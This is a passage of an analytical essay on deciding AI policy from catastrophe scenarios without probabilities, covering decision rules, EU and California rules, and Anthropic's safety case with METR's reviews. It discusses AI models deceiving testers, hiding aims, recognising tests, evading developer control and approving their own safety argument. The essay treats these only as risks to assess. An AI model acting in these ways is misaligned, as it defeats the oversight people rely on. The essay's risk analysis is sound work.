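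Computer worms are a partial precedent for getting out of reach, since they have spread much further than their creators intended. But a worm is tiny and can run on almost any computer, while the most capable AI systems need a lot of specialised hardware. The last two steps have no precedent. The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's steps were also much less worried than he was at around this point.

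So nobody has shown that this scenario is possible or impossible. It still deserves to be taken far more seriously than an alien invasion, because there is evidence for its early steps and people can look for signs of the later ones.

Deception in a safety test is an obvious warning sign, but it is weak evidence of a hidden aim if the testers' instructions pushed the system towards deceiving them, because the deception is then about as easy to explain without such an aim. It would be stronger evidence if it also appeared in ordinary use, when nobody had encouraged it, and served the same purpose each time. RAND's four requirements suggest other signs, such as AI systems gaining control over factories or running for long periods without human maintenance.

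An AI that was good enough at hiding might show none of these signs. This is a real difficulty, but anyone who uses it to explain away every reassuring result makes their scenario untestable. They could make it testable by predicting that less capable systems will try to hide and fail. If researchers looked hard and found no failed attempts, that would count against the scenario.

### An AI-enabled pandemic

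In another scenario, people who want to kill on a large scale use AI to make a pathogen they could not have made without it. They release the pathogen, it spreads faster than governments can contain it, and millions die.

Most of this chain is supported by evidence unrelated to AI. COVID-19 killed millions of people despite lockdowns and vaccines. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had already tried to use biological weapons. Those attacks failed even though the cult had money and trained scientists, so the practical obstacles are considerable. The important unsupported step is that AI removes enough of these obstacles for an attack to succeed. Axios reports fears that AI could make such weapons much easier to design, but design is only one of the obstacles.

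Researchers can test this step more directly than the later steps in the loss-of-control scenario. They can give two groups of beginners the same harmless laboratory tasks, let only one group use AI, and compare the results. If AI makes little difference across many trials, the scenario becomes much less plausible. If it makes a large difference, that would give some support to the scenario's weakest step, but making a pathogen is harder than these exercises.

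This scenario is better supported than loss of control as a way for millions of people to die, since it has one main unsupported step instead of two or three. For humanity to end, something would also have to kill the communities that isolate themselves. A small group of terrorists would probably have no way to do that, and an AI that could do it would need most of the capabilities on RAND's list. The extinction version therefore shares many of the unsupported steps of the loss-of-control scenario.

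### The opposite scenario

For almost any catastrophe that AI might cause, somebody can describe one that restraint might cause. If a government slows down its AI companies, a hostile state might overtake them and build the dangerous system instead. A pause in research might delay a vaccine that AI would have designed, and a natural pandemic might then kill millions of people the vaccine would have saved. If an opposite scenario is always available, judging by scenarios might seem to give no guidance.

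Sometimes it does recommend nothing. Ord and colleagues' pencil example is a true tie because neither side has a mechanism. With AI, both sides can describe mechanisms, so the four questions may distinguish between them.

Much of the danger in the story about the hostile state comes from the scenario it opposes. Anyone who tells this story because they fear the other state will lose control of its system has accepted that AI systems can escape control, and cannot also dismiss that as fantasy. The story also assumes that the other state would not stop. This has some historical support, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Finally, the story assumes that the other state's system would be more dangerous than one built by the government's own companies. Without evidence for that, there is little reason in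 the story to keep racing, since the catastrophe would be about as likely whoever won.

A treaty that restrained both states would remove the cause of this opposite scenario, but a working treaty is also a scenario. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines each plan's preconditions for viability, its main difficulties and what success would look like. A plan that depends on inspections but doesn't explain how inspectors would find a hidden data centre is missing a step, just as a vague catastrophe warning is.

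The vaccine story is a stronger counter-scenario because it doesn't borrow its support from another scenario, and natural pandemics certainly happen. Its main unsupported step is that AI would have produced a vaccine in time and nothing else would have. Its historical support and harm are similar to those of the AI-enabled pandemic, and both scenarios depend on how much difference AI makes. If the only choice is between allowing all AI research and stopping all of it, the four questions do not favour either side.

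The scenarios do favour one side when the measure is narrower. Suppose a government only requires companies to stop their models from helping with the most dangerous work on pathogens. Anyone proposing the opposite scenario must now explain how this particular rule would delay a vaccine. It might, because vaccine researchers sometimes need the same knowledge, but that adds a step that needs support, while the original scenario is unchanged.

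Vermeer rejects shutting AI down. He argues that people care a great deal about its likely benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument against a complete shutdown, but his team examined each obstacle to extinction, while he largely takes the benefits for granted. For AI to cure a major disease, every step from discovering a drug to getting it to patients must also succeed, and some of those steps may be as unsupported as any in the catastrophe scenarios.

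Some scenarios still cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a hostile state might lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and use the AI to conquer its neighbours. The second scenario does not depend on the first. Each has a complete chain of events that ends in unprecedented steps. Rapid progress in AI capabilities, the most visible early sign, would appear in either case, so it does not help a government decide which scenario to fear more.

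## How can a decision follow from scenarios without probabilities?

A government that cannot tell which scenario to fear more must still choose a policy, and doing nothing is one of the choices. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. Most of these rules start from a table that shows how well each policy would turn out in each scenario.

In the invented table below, a government is deciding what to do about more powerful AI. It can let companies continue, require them to get approval at each stage of development, or order a halt. The technology might prove harmless, cause serious accidents, or cause a catastrophe. Higher scores are better for society. A halt still scores below zero in the catastrophe scenario because someone abroad might ignore it.

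| Policy | Benign | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Staged approval | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −20 |

### Worst cases and regrets

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst scores here are −1,000 for continuing, −60 for staged approval and −20 for halting, so a government that follows maximin orders a halt. It would still order a halt if staged approval scored a million in the benign scenario, because maximin compares only the worst outcomes.

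Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. A policy's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best available policy there, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If AI is benign, continuing is best, so staged approval has a regret of 20 and halting a regret of 100. If AI is catastrophic, halting is best, so staged approval has a regret of 40 and continuing a regret of 980. Across all three scenarios, the largest regret is 980 for continuing, 100 for halting and 40 for staged approval, so staged approval is chosen.

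Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, while regret requires scores for how much better one outcome is than another. The cautious choice can also differ between the two rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the lake will recover only with the chemical, some think it will recover with or without it, and some think it will die either way. Hansson scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

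The worst outcome is a dead lake and sick animals (−17) with the chemical and a dead lake (−12) without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, though most people would probably be surprised that caution means letting the lake die. Others think minimax regret is the better rule for precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

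Under minimax regret, adding an option that will not be chosen can change which option is best. Suppose officials add a crash programme of defences to the AI table. It scores −200 in the benign and serious scenarios but 50 in the catastrophic one. Its regret in the benign scenario is 300, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score in a catastrophe to 50, which raises the largest regret of staged approval to 110, while the largest regret of halting stays at 100. The government should now order a halt instead of staged approval. This violates a basic consistency condition, described in Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options disappear.

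### Testing policies against many futures

Three scenarios are very few. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, in which analysts use computers to test policies against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts look for a policy that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

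*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a 2000 study in which Lempert and Robalino examined whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise energy-saving technology. They built a model of many different energy users whose decisions affect the economy and one another, and used it to compare a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Where they did not know a number, such as how much expensive energy slows economic growth, they used a plausible range. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the far larger number of possible combinations.

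Robalino and Lempert next found the five unknowns that mattered most to the decision, varied them, and calculated each policy's regret in every scenario. The combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies benefited from large-scale production or people could learn about them through use. Finally, analysts who use this method search the full range of possibilities for cases where the recommended policy fails, and revise the policy if they find any.

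Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable. In the invented table, if a policy may fall at most 50 points short of the best one in each scenario, only staged approval passes in all three. If the limit is 30 points, no policy passes in all three, but staged approval and halting each pass in two. Splitting the catastrophic scenario into two similar ones would then make halting look more robust, because it would pass in three of the four scenarios and staged approval in only two. Counting scenarios therefore amounts to giving each the same probability. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that measures of robustness may bring back the probabilities analysts were trying to avoid, though they think it may be possible to answer this objection.

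Climate researchers have partly solved this problem by using probabilities for only some uncertainties. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses expected value for uncertain numbers within a model of the climate and economy, but minimax regret for disagreements about how to build the model. The result supports faster cuts in emissions. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of such models, considers maximin often too conservative for this purpose.

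No comparable study of AI policy seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. A forum post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios and designing policies that perform well in almost all of them, but it reports no results. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) provides scenarios for British policymakers to plan with. Turning scenarios like these into a robust-decision study would require working out how each policy performs in each scenario, which would be hard without a reliable theory of how AI will develop.

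### How likely would the catastrophe have to be?

Instead of asking how likely a catastrophe is, officials can ask how likely it would have to be to change their choice. The break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe at which two policies have equal expected value. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the serious scenario and let p be the probability of the catastrophic one. The expected values are then:

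- Continue: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- Staged approval: 80(1 − p) − 60p = 80 − 140p
- Halt: −20p

Continuing and staged approval are equally good when 960p = 20, where p is the probability of catastrophe, so continuing is better only if p is below about 2.1%. Halting and staged approval are equally good when 120p = 80, so halting is better only if p is above about 67%. Staged approval is best for anything in between. Two officials who put the risk at 5% and 50% can therefore agree on the policy without agreeing on the probability. A probability bound may also be enough, since anyone confident that the risk is at most 50% can reject a halt.

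A rough probability range does not always settle the choice. The sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment gave estimates of 0.12% and 20%, which are on opposite sides of the 2.1% threshold. The thresholds also depend on the scores. If continuing scored −10,000 in a catastrophe, it would be the better choice only if the probability of catastrophe were below about 0.2%. The threshold approaches zero as the score gets worse, so officials eventually face the problem known as Pascal's mugging, in which a bad enough outcome determines the choice even if it is extremely unlikely.

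Adding the serious scenario back also strengthens the case against continuing. If the serious scenario has a 10% probability, continuing is better than staged approval only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 1.1%. If the serious scenario's probability is above about 22%, staged approval is better however unlikely the catastrophe is. All these figures assume that the policy changes only how bad each scenario would be. If an approval scheme also made a catastrophe less likely, officials would need a separate probability of catastrophe for each policy.

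The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends a similar method to regulators in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). In his example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they cannot say which benefit is likelier, because even the smallest exceeds the cost. But the method fails if the possible gains and losses both run from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars, or to human extinction, and nobody can put any limits on the probabilities. Sunstein thinks such complete uncertainty is rare but does occur, and that a new technology may involve it.

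### When to plan for the worst

The precautionary principle is a family of ideas about acting against a danger before anyone has proved it exists. At the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, governments adopted a fairly weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners proposed a stronger version. It calls for precautions against threats of harm and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out a risky activity. Philosophers mostly ask when precaution is rational.

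The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends a version based on maximin. He imagines a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the probabilities, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and added a fourth:

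1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

According to Hopster, who writes about precaution and climate uncertainty, everyone who studies the principle seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. But Sunstein points out that someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic seems to know something about its probability. A defender of Gardiner could answer that we can know a few threats are negligible without knowing how likely the rest are. Officials would still need a way to decide which scenarios are realistic enough to include in the table.

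Critics have also objected to reducing precaution to one rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

The second condition causes the most trouble in practice. People hardly need a principle to tell them to avoid a possible disaster when doing so means giving up almost nothing, but precautions usually require giving up much more. Gardiner thought climate change met the condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions, but Sunstein replies that following maximin would mean much higher energy prices and probably more poverty. Eliminating the worst AI scenarios would also mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

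In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in a few situations, including when nobody can assign probabilities. In 2024 he suggested that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities.

In the invented table, moving from continuing to staged approval improves the worst outcome by 940 points and lowers the outcome by 20 points if AI is benign, which is a good case for precaution. Moving from staged approval to a halt improves the worst outcome by only another 40 points, and it lowers the outcome by another 80 in the benign scenario and by 20 in the serious one. Sunstein's questions therefore support staged approval much more strongly than a halt, although a strict follower of maximin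 would choose the halt.

A limited budget is another reason not to follow maximin everywhere. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, as well as many lesser but still very bad dangers. If it spends everything on the catastrophes, it will have nothing left for the lesser dangers, some of which are 90% likely. He also wants regulators to consider best cases, since a new technology may bring "miracles" that are as hard to predict as disasters. But when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

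### Would maximin stop people crossing the street?

The economist Harsanyi (1975) gave the best-known objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* In his example, a New Yorker is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly there to take it. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so anyone who follows maximin must stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street or get married.

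Gardiner's conditions exclude this example because airlines' long accident records allow the probability of a crash to be estimated, and because the New Yorker cares a lot about the better job. Harsanyi anticipated a reply of this kind. He accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but thought this happened only where expected value would give almost the same advice, so the rule added nothing. This objection is strong when people have a usable probability, but without one they cannot calculate the expected value that is supposed to make maximin unnecessary.

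Another objection is that precaution rules out every option. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argued that there are risks on all sides, so anyone who tries to take precautions against everything would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". In the table, every policy has a negative score somewhere, so a ban on risking any harm would exclude all three. Maximin avoids this problem because it compares the policies' worst outcomes and always leaves at least one option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. A sensible version would still have to count the harm that the precaution itself might do.

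The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precaution is incoherent in a more technical sense, and Stewart has extended his proofs to cases where people cannot compare all the probabilities or values. One proof concerns a rule that rejects an option whenever it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, provided neither chance is negligible. This directly conflicts with the modest claim that there is at least one pair of options where taking the more dangerous one is acceptable, perhaps because its benefits are enormous. People can keep the rule if they accept that no benefit ever justifies such an increase in danger. Few would accept that for every policy, so most need a form of precaution that allows some trade-offs.

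### Does every choice imply a probability?

Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose he lets someone choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if the candidate loses. If they bet on a win, they are acting as if a win is at least 50% likely. Someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, even if they say they have no probabilities. In the two-scenario version of the table, a government that prefers a halt to staged approval is acting as if the catastrophe were at least 67% likely. If officials would be embarrassed to defend that figure, they have a good reason to reconsider the halt.

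Sunstein accepts that choices reveal probabilities in this sense, but denies that this makes the probabilities well founded. An observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, yet nobody would conclude that the dogs never face uncertainty. He makes the same reply to economists who think maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk averse. He says their objection assumes that the people choosing have probabilities, which they lack in the relevant cases.

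Harsanyi's own example also shows that a single choice may reveal only a wide range of probabilities. The bet on a win is compatible with any probability from 50% to 100%. A government that chooses staged approval is acting as if the risk were somewhere between 2.1% and 67%, a range too wide to count as an estimate. Harsanyi relied on mathematical results that do give a precise probability, but only for people whose preferences meet strict conditions. In the usual version, such people either prefer one of any two options or find them equally good. Someone who can do neither for some pair of options has incomplete preferences. They may have no exact break-even point, so their choices need not reveal an exact probability.

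### Working with a range of probabilities

Some decision theorists represent this uncertainty with imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Stewart describes a two-step rule for using them. The first step, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, is to keep every option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. The second is to find each remaining option's lowest expected value across the set, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.

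Suppose officials think the probability of catastrophe could be anything from 1% to 30%, and again leave out the serious scenario. Continuing is best near the bottom of the range and staged approval is best in the rest. Halting is never best, so they drop it. The other two options have their lowest expected values at 30%, where continuing has −230 and staged approval has 38. The officials choose staged approval because its lowest value is higher.

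The rule gives the same answer as expected value when the set contains a single probability. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 100%, halting passes the first step and ranks best in the second, as it does under maximin. The rule therefore connects expected value with maximin, and people become less pessimistic as they learn enough to narrow the range. Some philosophers would reverse the steps, so that people first avoid catastrophe and only then consider expected value.

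In this method, the reason for caution is that the probabilities are unknown. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by risk-avoidance, or giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Better forecasts of AI risk would remove the first reason for caution but not Buchak's.

People may also be unsure how to score the outcomes. Stewart asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in the lives of millions, and someone might be unable to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. They can use several sets of scores and keep each policy that is best on at least one. But this can eliminate a compromise. If continuing is best on one set, halting is best on the other and staged approval is second on both, staged approval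 is eliminated at the first step. It can stay only if the government also accepts a set of scores between the two.

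## Where do AI rules and developers already judge risk by scenarios?

The European Union's code of practice for AI and California's law on advanced AI both require companies to work out how their models could cause a catastrophe and what they will do about it. Companies can answer in words rather than numbers, and neither document requires them to use maximin, minimax regret or any other formal decision rule. The leading developers were already making similar assessments voluntarily. The value of these judgements depends on who chooses the scenarios, who judges them and what would show that the judges were wrong.

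### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They assumed the chapter would be relevant to only about 5 to 15 companies.

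A company that signs the code must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, models how the harm could happen, estimates its probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company chooses the scenarios, and the code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate".

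The code does call for a probability, but a word such as "unlikely" is enough. A company may express its risk estimate as a percentage range, a label such as "moderate" or "critical", or a combination such as unlikely with high impact. The estimate may also have little effect on the final decision, because companies can define their risk tiers purely by what a model is able to do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

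The code is stricter about dates. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and must explain its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Within a few years, officials at the EU's AI Office, who receive the unredacted document, will be able to check these forecasts, but not an estimate that a catastrophe is unlikely.

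The code also requires a company to leave a safety margin that accounts for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that people get around, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose past assessments were inaccurate should therefore leave a bigger margin, although the code doesn't specify how much bigger.

The company judges its own scenarios first. Before selling the model, it must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is probably the code's most useful rule for judging scenarios, because the company has to say in advance what would prove it wrong. But the company writes those conditions, and it has an interest in choosing ones that nobody is likely to observe.

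### California's law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

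- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition has numbers for the harm but none for the probability. Instead, it requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this wording with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. A 2% chance of killing thousands of people could well be foreseeable and material, but few people would call it probable.

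Developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they check whether a model has crossed them. Lawmakers chose the three kinds of incident, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. The company must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they cannot overrule the company.

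This law requires a company to follow its own framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that carefully and honestly calls a risk low, and then causes a disaster, may therefore have broken neither rule. In the Cassini case, Judge Ezra similarly asked whether NASA had looked hard at the dangers, not whether its figures were right.

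The law may do more good by collecting evidence. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including any in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. From 2027, state officials must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents every year, which may eventually show whether the early steps of the loss-of-control scenario are happening.

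### Turning a scenario into a threshold

In their safety frameworks, developers mostly start from a scenario, identify the step where AI would make the difference, and set a threshold at the ability to supply that step. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes how Anthropic maps the attackers, their methods and the resulting harm, then tests whether a model is close to having the capabilities the attackers would need. It also found no public safety framework for several other companies.

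Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a scenario to set a threshold for AI models. A well-funded team tries to develop a new biological or chemical weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Today, the team's main obstacle would be recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place.

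Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress became twice as fast as normal and automation was a plausible reason. Both tests use numbers to measure what AI can do or how fast it is improving, not how likely a catastrophe is.

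OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both set capability thresholds by considering how a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, rates a capability "high" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. Neither company named a probability of catastrophe at which it would have to stop.

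Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, even though a threshold sounds more objective than a verdict on a scenario. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

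Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version had matched each level of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The new version recommends that every developer past a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic no longer promises to meet this standard whatever its competitors do. It argues that if one careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

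This argument has the same form as the story about a hostile state overtaking a cautious one and needs the same kind of support. Anthropic concedes that the situation has not happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to plan for.

### A safety case in practice

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a main claim about a particular system, smaller claims that would together make the main one true, and evidence for each. A good one also lists its assumptions and what could undermine them. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, Anthropic was the first model developer to make "something like a safety case", in a report it published in 2025.

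Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a much longer successor. It covers three dangers: AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, which researchers call misalignment; automated research; and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that only the argument about misalignment is formalised. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic describes specific pathways by which a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting could lead to catastrophe.
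2. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
3. It argues that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely.
4. It argues that its safeguards, such as monitoring and code review, would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.
5. It argues that its list of pathways is good enough, rates the risk from each, lists the argument's limitations and gives an overall verdict.

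Anthropic grades its verbal estimates of likelihood quite finely. It gives four reasons for thinking that unknown, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Two of them, its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, each support the rating "unlikely". The other two, its experience with adversarially designed training and the way it trained the current models, each support the rating "somewhat unlikely".

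Combining four moderate reasons into a strong one is reasonable if their errors are independent. If each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong only once in 625 times. But a model that recognised tests could behave well in the current ones, and its predecessors could have done the same, so two of the four reasons might fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

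Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a dangerous aim throughout its behaviour. The verdict for that pathway therefore relies mainly on the model not having such an aim.

The company's claim that its list of pathways includes enough scenarios also deserves scrutiny, because the company chose the scenarios itself.

Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's explanation, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. This is a sensible way to allow for assessment error without numbers, since surprising incidents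 can reduce confidence in an argument without refuting any particular step. However, readers can't tell from the labels how much more risk "low" represents than "very low".

Anthropic also had Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, review the argument, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The model might well find factual mistakes, but its approval is very weak evidence that it has no hidden aims, because a model with hidden aims would also have strong reason to approve.

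### What outside reviewers accepted and disputed

The most detailed outside reviews come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It has reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times, and has sometimes agreed with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it.

In early 2026, METR reviewed an earlier version of the misalignment argument, about Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026), but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was also more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its capabilities.

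Those weeks are better evidence about some steps than others. If the model had been far more capable than Anthropic thought, some of its many users would probably have noticed. But a few weeks without incident are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, just as one safe launch did little to test NASA's estimates for Cassini.

METR was more critical of another part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim, which is different from concluding that the risk was high.

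By August the disagreement had shifted to whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This matters even though both sides called the risk low, because an early warning is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

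METR saw a private version of the August report and a lot of other unpublished data, so it could check more than an outsider working only from the public version. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's published review, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the removed information.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The company decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so wrongly deciding that it hasn't could remove the requirement for outside review. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can ask for a review at any time. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next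 time.

Some claims in a safety case can be shown to be wrong without a catastrophe. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. Any argument that assumed the filters covered every chat would have been wrong, and someone with access to the company's systems could have shown it. It is much harder to show that a hidden aim was wrongly judged "very unlikely", even after finding one, because very unlikely things sometimes happen.

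After METR's November review, Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks fit, so the pause alone doesn't show that a model had crossed a threshold.

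### Should regulators require a number?

The EU code's drafters appeal to the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from scientific data, so a company can't avoid its duties by saying that nobody knows the probability. California's lawmakers gave no explicit reason for leaving probability out of their definition. Their stated aims were transparency and early warning, which companies can provide without estimating probabilities.

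Anthropic asks for arguments because it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It had tried to be more precise in an early version of its policy, which called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that tests gave warning before a larger model became dangerous. In 2024 the company reported that it could not make confident predictions about such a buffer with its methods, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

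Engineers have estimated the probability of nuclear accidents since the 1970s by breaking them down into component failures. Jackson and colleagues point out that this method works when people can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings.

Touzet and colleagues think regulators should require numerical risk estimates anyway. They argue that "scenarios without estimation cannot support real decision-making trade-offs", and that capability scores cannot replace risk estimates. They also think safety cases are not a substitute, because these don't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. In one arrangement they propose, developers would estimate the risks, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits on tolerable risk.

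The current rules leave a lot open. The EU code requires "state-of-the-art" methods of modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what those are, so two companies could both comply while using methods that nobody can compare.

But a numerical limit is only as reliable as the estimates compared with it. Suppose a regulator allowed a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment would say the industry was well within the limit, while the concerned group would say it was at 20 times the limit. A company could therefore comply by hiring sceptics to make its estimates. Auditors could catch bad arithmetic and careless methods, but they would have no past catastrophes to check the estimates against.

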